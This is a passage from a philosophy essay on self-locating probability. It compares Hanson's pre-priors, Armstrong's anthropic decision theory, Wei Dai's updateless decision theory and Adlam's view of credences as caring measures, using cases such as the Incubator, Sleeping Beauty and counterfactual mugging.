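The pre-agent also has to be unsure which being it will become. In Hanson's model, pre-agent i already knows that it will be agent i, so the model doesn't cover the thought that you might have been a lizard. If we write r for the rule, the natural replacement is

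q(E given that I am i, and r) = p_i(E given that I am i).

Here q is a single pre-prior over all centers that everyone uses, and p_i is the ur-prior that r gives to agent i. But this condition is easy to satisfy. Suppose humans and grid creatures have different ur-priors, and everyone can tell which kind they are. Only the part of the human ur-prior that covers human centers affects a human's credences, and the same goes for the grid creatures. We can take the human part of one and the grid part of the other, rescale each to a total of 1/2, and combine them. The result is a single ur-prior that gives every being the credences it already had.

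Asking whether all beings should share an ur-prior therefore means little until we add a rule about what form it must take. Center indifference is one such rule. When humans and grid creatures live in different regions of the same worlds, it rules out combined priors like the table for John and Mary, and it requires beings who have pooled their information to agree.

When no world contains both humans and grid creatures, center indifference doesn't connect their shares, but they have nothing left to disagree about, because each kind can rule out every world that contains only the other. Even if each uses a reference machine that favors its own experiences, neither has to change any credence about its own world. The relative weight of the two sets of laws matters to a being whose evidence fits both, such as someone who can't tell whether they are made of atoms or are a pattern in a grid.

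Hanson's argument about origins is also weaker here. The sisters know of a process that could have given each of them the other's gene. No known process assigns priors to beings in separate possible worlds, so there is no chance of their having received each other's. You could still assume that a swap was equally likely, but you would be relying on a principle of indifference rather than biology.

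Sharing a prior also requires both beings to assign probabilities to the same set of possibilities, and a creature whose experiences are unlike ours may have no way to represent some of the claims we care about. If there are infinitely many possible rules, each may have a probability of zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability is then undefined. Lederman notes that Aumann's theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many states.

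The argument is stronger for aliens who share a universe with us, including those in regions with different effective laws. Hanson points out that humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment. An alien's prior about danger may therefore differ from ours because it fits the alien's surroundings, and pre-rationality allows such differences. But it is hard to see how natural selection could have favored the right prior in either species about how many observers exist in distant regions. If each species accepts that it could have evolved the other's prior on that question regardless of the truth, neither can keep a different prior just because it has a different body.

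## Whether decisions need such a prior

Arguments about priors over observers often appeal to bets. If most people who follow a rule come out ahead, that seems to count in the rule's favor. Some authors conclude instead that you can work out what to do from how probable each world is, how your choice is tied to other people's, and whose gains you care about. If so, there may be no further fact about how probable it is that you are one observer rather than another.

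### Tickets in the Incubator

In the Incubator, a fair coin decides whether a machine fills only cell 1 (tails) or all 100 cells (heads). Suppose everyone who wakes can spend x on a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The occupants have the same evidence and reason in the same way, so either all of them buy or none do.

Suppose they want the greatest total gain. After tails, one person gains 1 − x. After heads, 100 people lose x each. The expected total is

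1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × 100x = (1 − 101x)/2,

so they should buy at any price below 1/101. If they want the greatest average gain per person, the 100 losses after heads average out to a single x. The expected average is then

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

and they should buy at any price below 1/2. Both calculations use only the coin's chance of 1/2, yet the two prices match the credences in tails that self-indication and self-sampling give on waking.

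The match also holds if the machine sells tickets only to someone who has seen that they are in cell 1. There is now one buyer in either world, so a group that cares about the total breaks even at a price of 1/2. For a group that cares about the average, the buyer's loss after heads is spread over 100 people, so the break-even price rises to 100/101.

| What the buyers want to maximize | Break-even price on waking | Break-even price after seeing "cell 1" | Rule with the same credences in tails |
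|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1/101 | 1/2 | Self-indication |
| Average gain | 1/2 | 100/101 | Self-sampling |

One can't infer what anyone believes from the prices. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair, but has to buy 100 tickets if it lands heads and one if it lands tails, will also pay no more than 1/101 per ticket. An occupant with a credence of 1/2 in tails who counts all 100 purchases therefore pays the same as one with a credence of 1/101 who considers only her own ticket. An occupant who used the lower credence and also counted all the purchases would pay no more than 1/10,001.

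Armstrong (2011) describes this overlap in general terms in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice causes, while under evidential decision theory, you can treat your choice as evidence of what your copies will choose. An evidential decision theorist who uses self-sampling generally acts like a causal decision theorist who uses self-indication, so you can't infer either person's credences from their behavior.

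### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong responds by leaving the disputed credences out of his theory. It uses the agents' preferences, the fact that identical agents decide alike, and the probabilities that an outsider would assign to the worlds.

Armstrong starts with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, a Beauty who will give all her money to one cause knows that her later selves will buy two coupons after tails and one after heads, so she would want them to pay up to £2/3 for each. If she cares instead about the average gain per awakening, she would want them to pay up to £1/2. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit to a future decision unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something else, so Beauty will follow Sunday's plan when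 she wakes.

In the Incubator, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that problems with the same choices, probabilities and consequences should be decided the same way, however they arose. We can then imagine that the machine copied an earlier person, who could have made a plan. In support of the principle, he considers an agent who has forgotten how the experiment began and who, it seems, wouldn't pay to have the memory back while she made her decision.

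Selfish agents need another principle: if two situations offer the same possible joint choices, with the same payoffs for each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both. But Armstrong finds that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Suppose heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White, with equal chances, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, a world with only Snow White in it is worth nothing to her, and her expected gain from buying is

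1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x.

She should pay up to 2/3. If she instead counts whichever woman exists after heads as herself, because the two are psychologically identical, the last term becomes 1/2 × x and her limit is 1/2. The physical version allows for a world without her, which is what a null center represents. Deciding what it means to be selfish therefore raises the earlier question about null centers again.

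Averaging also makes the best choice depend on whom you include. If occupants of the Incubator who average care equally about 10 people outside it, their break-even price falls from 1/2 to 1/11. With a million outsiders, it is close to 1/101. Armstrong regards this as a familiar difficulty with caring about averages. Self-samplers have the same problem, since their credences change in the same way when they add outsiders to the population.

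Armstrong applies the theory to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is nearly certain that the universe is large. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. A philosopher who wants the greatest total benefit for everyone will bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if he is right, a trillion trillion people win. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, but by Armstrong's own account of selfishness, this holds only for the psychological kind. A philosopher who cares only about his own body would accept the extreme odds too.

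In Armstrong's version of the Doomsday argument, you choose between a coupon that pays £1 if an event that ensures humanity's survival occurs and one that pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. Suppose each event has probability 1/2, and that there will be 100 billion people in all without the first event and 100 trillion with it. Someone who cares about average welfare will value the second coupon about 500 times as much, because a pound raises the average more in a small population, while someone who cares about total welfare will be indifferent. Armstrong concludes that this apparent fear of extinction is only a quirk of caring about averages.

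Observers with different bodies may not decide alike. To cover them, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Identical agents who believe they will choose alike do choose alike, so that linking is self-confirming. If they believe they will choose differently, they still choose alike, so that linking is not. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility given the linking.

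When the agents aren't identical, there may be several ways to link their decisions, and some will favor one agent over another. Armstrong assumes that the agents have already agreed how to divide the gains, and doesn't supply a method for doing so. A human and a creature with an alien mind might therefore avoid arguing about the probability of being each of them, but still argue about how much each should get.

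### Choosing a policy before you know who you are

Wei Dai, who gave up UDASSA for this approach, goes further and drops updating altogether. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he models an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. A possible world is another program, which may run S in several places. Choosing Y fixes what S returns everywhere it runs on input X. The agent has preferences over how all these world-programs turn out, and picks the output with the best overall result. Because it is choosing for every place where S runs on X, it never asks which of them it is in.

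Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference from ordinary updating. You have $100. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and, after heads, asks you for the money. After tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. If you update on having seen heads, paying loses $100. But an agent disposed to pay, like Dai's, ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050, while one disposed to refuse always has $100. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the approach, causal and evidential decision theorists would see the value of agreeing in advance to pay but would refuse once asked.

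Such an agent can still respond to evidence. Dai's other example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. After seeing one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, as Bayes's theorem requires. The agent finds this by working out which answer to that input would give the best scores across all the orders in which the balls might come out. It can ignore worlds where it never receives that input, since its answer makes no difference there.

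A later version of the theory chooses answers to all inputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

EU(f) = sum over all histories E of M(f, E) × U(E).

Here f is a policy that assigns an output to each input, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The agent finds the best policy before looking at its input. *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* shows why this matters with a case in which one copy of you learns that its number is 1 and another learns that its number is 2. Each gets $10 if they pick different options from A and B, and nothing otherwise. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either option, but the policy "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2" always gets both copies $10.

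The same page reprints the thought experiment that Dai used against treating yourself as a random observer-moment. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy must guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if the guess is right. If you count observers, your credence in 0 would be 91 percent, because there are 91 copies of you in the one case where the die shows 0 and one copy in each of the other nine. But Dai would guess "not 0", because that guess helps your family in nine cases out of ten.

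A commenter replies that 91 percent may still be the right credence, because the family gets paid once however many copies guess correctly. The reply is fair but needs a rule for sharing credit. If each of the 91 copies claims 1/91 of the credit for the family's support, the weight on 0 falls from 91 percent to 1 percent, against 9 percent for the other results, and the copies guess "not 0" as they should. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, reaches the same guess without the 91 percent credence or the sharing rule. He concludes that the weight of your own observer-moment doesn't matter, only the weights of the outcomes you can affect, and that these can express how much you care about each outcome.

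### The axiom of independence

Dai also argues that uncertainty about who you are strains the standard theory of rational preference. One of that theory's assumptions is the axiom of independence. It says that for any outcomes A, B and C, and any probability p above zero, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer

p chance of A, otherwise C

to

p chance of B, otherwise C.

The usual justification is that only one of the outcomes will happen, so what you would have got in the other case shouldn't affect whether you prefer A or B. This justification fails when p is the probability of being at one place rather than another in the same world, because both places are real.

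In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to be immune. If exactly one vaccine works and you have no idea which, you are indifferent between "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B". By the axiom, you should also be indifferent between getting vaccine A whoever you are and getting A if you are the original but B if you are the copy. Yet if you both press A, there is a 1/2 chance that neither of you is immune, while if you both press C, one of you certainly is.

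You can keep the axiom by describing each outcome as what happens to both of you. Button C then leads to "each of us has a different vaccine", and the only uncertainty left is about which vaccine works. But the probability of being the original no longer appears in the calculation, which is Dai's point. The conflict arises only when the value of what happens to one copy depends on what happens to the other. If you care only about your own immunity, or add up the benefits to the two of you, the usual calculation works. So the example shows that expected utility can't always be built from probabilities of being someone, but not that those probabilities are meaningless.

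### Adlam's case against self-location

Adlam holds that any pure self-locating credences, where all the candidates are in the same world, are rationally permissible if they obey the laws of probability.

Adlam's practical argument targets claims such as "90 percent of the prisoners who bet this way will win". These rest on the assumption that a bettor wants to maximize the total winnings of everyone in her situation, but she might not. In an example Adlam adapts from the philosopher David Albert, someone makes five copies of you and destroys the original. The copies spend a year in comas. Each gets a number from the list 1, 1, 2, 4, 10 and food in proportion to it, so they wake with very different masses. They bet on their own numbers before learning anything about their size.

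If every copy counts equally, they should all bet on 1, since two of the five will win. But they might think a larger amount of a person matters more, and so weight each copy's winnings by mass. If mass is proportional to the number, the copy with number 10 has 10/18 of the total weight and the two copies with number 1 have 2/18 between them, so all five should bet on 10.

In general, let W(i) be the winnings of observer i and c(i) be how much those winnings count. If the goal is to maximize

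sum of c(i) × W(i),

then the credences that lead to the best bets are

p(i) = c(i) / (sum of all the c's).

The credences therefore restate the goal. If you bet on a die and decide that you want to win the most money, you still have to find out how often each side comes up. In the pure self-locating case, nothing remains to find out once you have chosen the goal. Adlam compares such credences to a "caring measure", a term she takes from Hilary Greaves's work on many-worlds quantum mechanics, and argues that rationality doesn't determine how you should care. The one restriction she considers is that the weights can't be negative, because negative weights would lead everyone to accept bets on which they all lose.

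She thinks repeating the bet doesn't help, because seeing which credences pay off over time would require following one observer from round to round. An outsider could then identify that observer by their record of earlier results, so the uncertainty would no longer be pure. Azhar and colleagues instead count the fraction of clones who end up ahead, which avoids this problem only by giving every clone the same c(i).

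Adlam's other argument is about truth rather than winnings. When you have no reason to favor any candidate, dividing your credence equally gives different results depending on how you divide up the cases, a difficulty known as Bertrand's paradox. Adlam uses the example of a needle dropped on floorboards. You could treat all angles between the needle and the boards as equally likely, or all distances that the needle might extend across them. If the needle is as long as the boards are wide, the first choice gives it a 64 percent chance of crossing a crack, and the second gives it 50 percent.

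How someone drops a real needle determines which division to use. If they drop it without looking, all angles are equally likely, but if they aim at the cracks, the angles need a different distribution. Adlam thinks equal division works in everyday life because our sense of what is natural tends to match the symmetries of the processes around us. But no process assigns you to one of several bodies, so there are no such symmetries for a division to match, whether we count one case per observer or one per kilogram of observer.

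David Builes defends center indifference by arguing that it specifies how to divide the cases, with one case per center. Adlam replies that a rule counting every side of a die as one case does this too, but is wrong for loaded dice. Builes also argues that nothing favors one center over another, since neither is simpler or explains more. Adlam distinguishes reasons that balance from situations where no reason could ever bear on the question. In those situations, reasons are equally absent however you divide the cases. She also suspects that counting each consciousness as one case gives consciousness a special role that is hard to justify unless minds are something more than matter.

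Adlam also rejects Elga's coma argument. She argues that once Al is told he is either the original after heads or the duplicate after tails, each world has only one candidate for who he is, so this is no longer a case of pure uncertainty. She concludes that his new credence in heads need not match any ratio of his earlier credences. This objection is weak by itself, because it relies on the claim that the earlier credences have no correct ratio, which Elga denies.

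The argument from Bertrand's paradox shows that equal shares don't follow merely from having no reason to favor one possibility over another, but it doesn't show that every assignment of probabilities is reasonable. Suppose you are one of 1,000 indistinguishable observers, and you know that none of them lives in a computer simulation. You can be certain that you don't. If you know instead that exactly one of them does, it seems you should be nearly certain that you don't. Adlam's view allows you to be 99 percent confident that you are the one. She replies that your certainty in the first case is about whether your kind of experience is compatible with being simulated, and that this changes abruptly as soon as one simulated observer has it. That is true of kinds of experience, but it doesn't make it sensible to be 99 percent confident that you are the simulated observer.

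Adlam concludes from this that you may give a low credence to being a Boltzmann brain, even if most beings with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. She thinks you also have a good practical reason to bet that way, since a Boltzmann brain won't last long enough to benefit from winning. The same holds for simulations. In a multiverse, no rule requires you to match your credence about which universe you are in to the number of observers in each, even if the numbers are finite. An explanation of the constants of nature that depends on such credences therefore rests partly on a subjective attitude, and she warns against inferring that a multiverse exists because it would explain the constants. Her argument doesn't affect Carter's weaker principle, that we must find ourselves where observers can exist, because that principle is certain and doesn't involve dividing credence.

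### When nothing is at stake

If probabilities of being someone only guide choices or express concern, they should serve no purpose when you can't affect anything. But even then, evidence still seems to bear on which theory is true. In the physical constant case, someone who reads 34.31 and only wants to know which theory is true seems to have learned a good deal, even if both theories imply that people just like her get every possible reading.

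Adlam's position makes it hard to explain how we learn from experiments. To keep free choices out of our credences about whole worlds, she suggests updating by a method such as compartmentalized conditionalization, under which experiments can't distinguish between theories of very large universes. A milder version of her view would do better. Suppose the experimenters' weights are unequal but settled before the readings and unrelated to them. Each person has a 1/20 chance of reading 34.31 on the first theory and a 1/1,000 chance on the second. Weighting the experimenters doesn't change these chances, so the reading still favors the first theory by a factor of 50. We can therefore learn from the experiment without equal weights, but we have to rule out weights that favor whoever gets a particular reading, which Adlam's view doesn't do.

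An updateless agent can reply that its policy already responds to the evidence. If the two theories have even odds and equal populations, and everyone who reads 34.31 is offered a ticket that pays 1 if the first theory is true, then fifty times as many people will buy on the first theory as on the second. The group therefore breaks even at a price of 50/51, about 0.98, which is also the ordinary updated credence. The result is the same whether the agent cares about totals or averages. The agent could also have the goal of making accurate predictions instead of money, as in Dai's urn.

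The result still depends on how the gains add up. If the whole population shared a single ticket, bought once if anybody read 34.31, the break-even price would be 1/2, because somebody would read it under either theory. Accuracy scores have the same problem. Armstrong notes that Beauty's score depends on whether we count the awakenings or the experiments in which she is right. It would be strange if what you learn about physics from a reading depended on how a group shares its tickets, and this is a good reason to believe that there is a credence behind the policy.

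### Caring in place of probability

Replacing probabilities with concern may also fail to solve the original problem. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* discusses whether the weights we put on possible worlds are beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds we are in, degrees of reality, or degrees of caring. Dai finds all of these arbitrary, since any particular set of weights contains information that must have come from somewhere. He leans toward caring because we seem to be allowed arbitrary values, but admits that this may only add to the hard problems we already have about values.

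A commenter asks why he shouldn't then care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai answers that people don't have such preferences. He says that if someone proved all possible worlds were real, the commenter would presumably not start spending all his money on lottery tickets. The commenter agrees that this is a good point, but still thinks there is a question about what he would experience. He remembers that wishing for things has never worked, which seems to him like evidence about the world and not about his values.

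A total-utility agent still faces the choices that made a prior difficult to construct. It has to decide how much a lizard's gain counts compared with a human's, which is the same choice as setting the observerhood weight. It also has to decide whether a creature that thinks 1,000 times as fast gets 1,000 times the concern, and how to compare creatures whose worlds share no unit of time. With infinitely many beneficiaries, the totals may be infinite. Armstrong says that his theory still works if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options, but a bounded utility can't simply add up everyone's gains. Both approaches also need a prior over worlds. In the Incubator, a coin toss supplies this prior, but nothing similar supplies probabilities for different sets of fundamental laws.

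Some of the difficulty disappears because an updateless agent can ignore every world where its choice makes no difference. For example, a human whose decisions never affect creatures in a grid of cells doesn't need to compare those creatures' weight with that of humans, even if the two would favor very different reference machines. Disagreement also becomes less puzzling, because two beings who care about different things may not owe each other an explanation, whereas two with different priors about the same question seem to.

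The drawback is that beliefs then depend on desires. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores whether a causal decision theorist with suitable self-locating beliefs could arrive at the policy that is best in advance. These beliefs may cover her future actions as well as her present state, but they may not depend on what she values. Adlam's credences, by contrast, change whenever the goal does. A person who stops caring about Boltzmann brains becomes confident that she isn't one, without learning anything new about the universe or her place in it.
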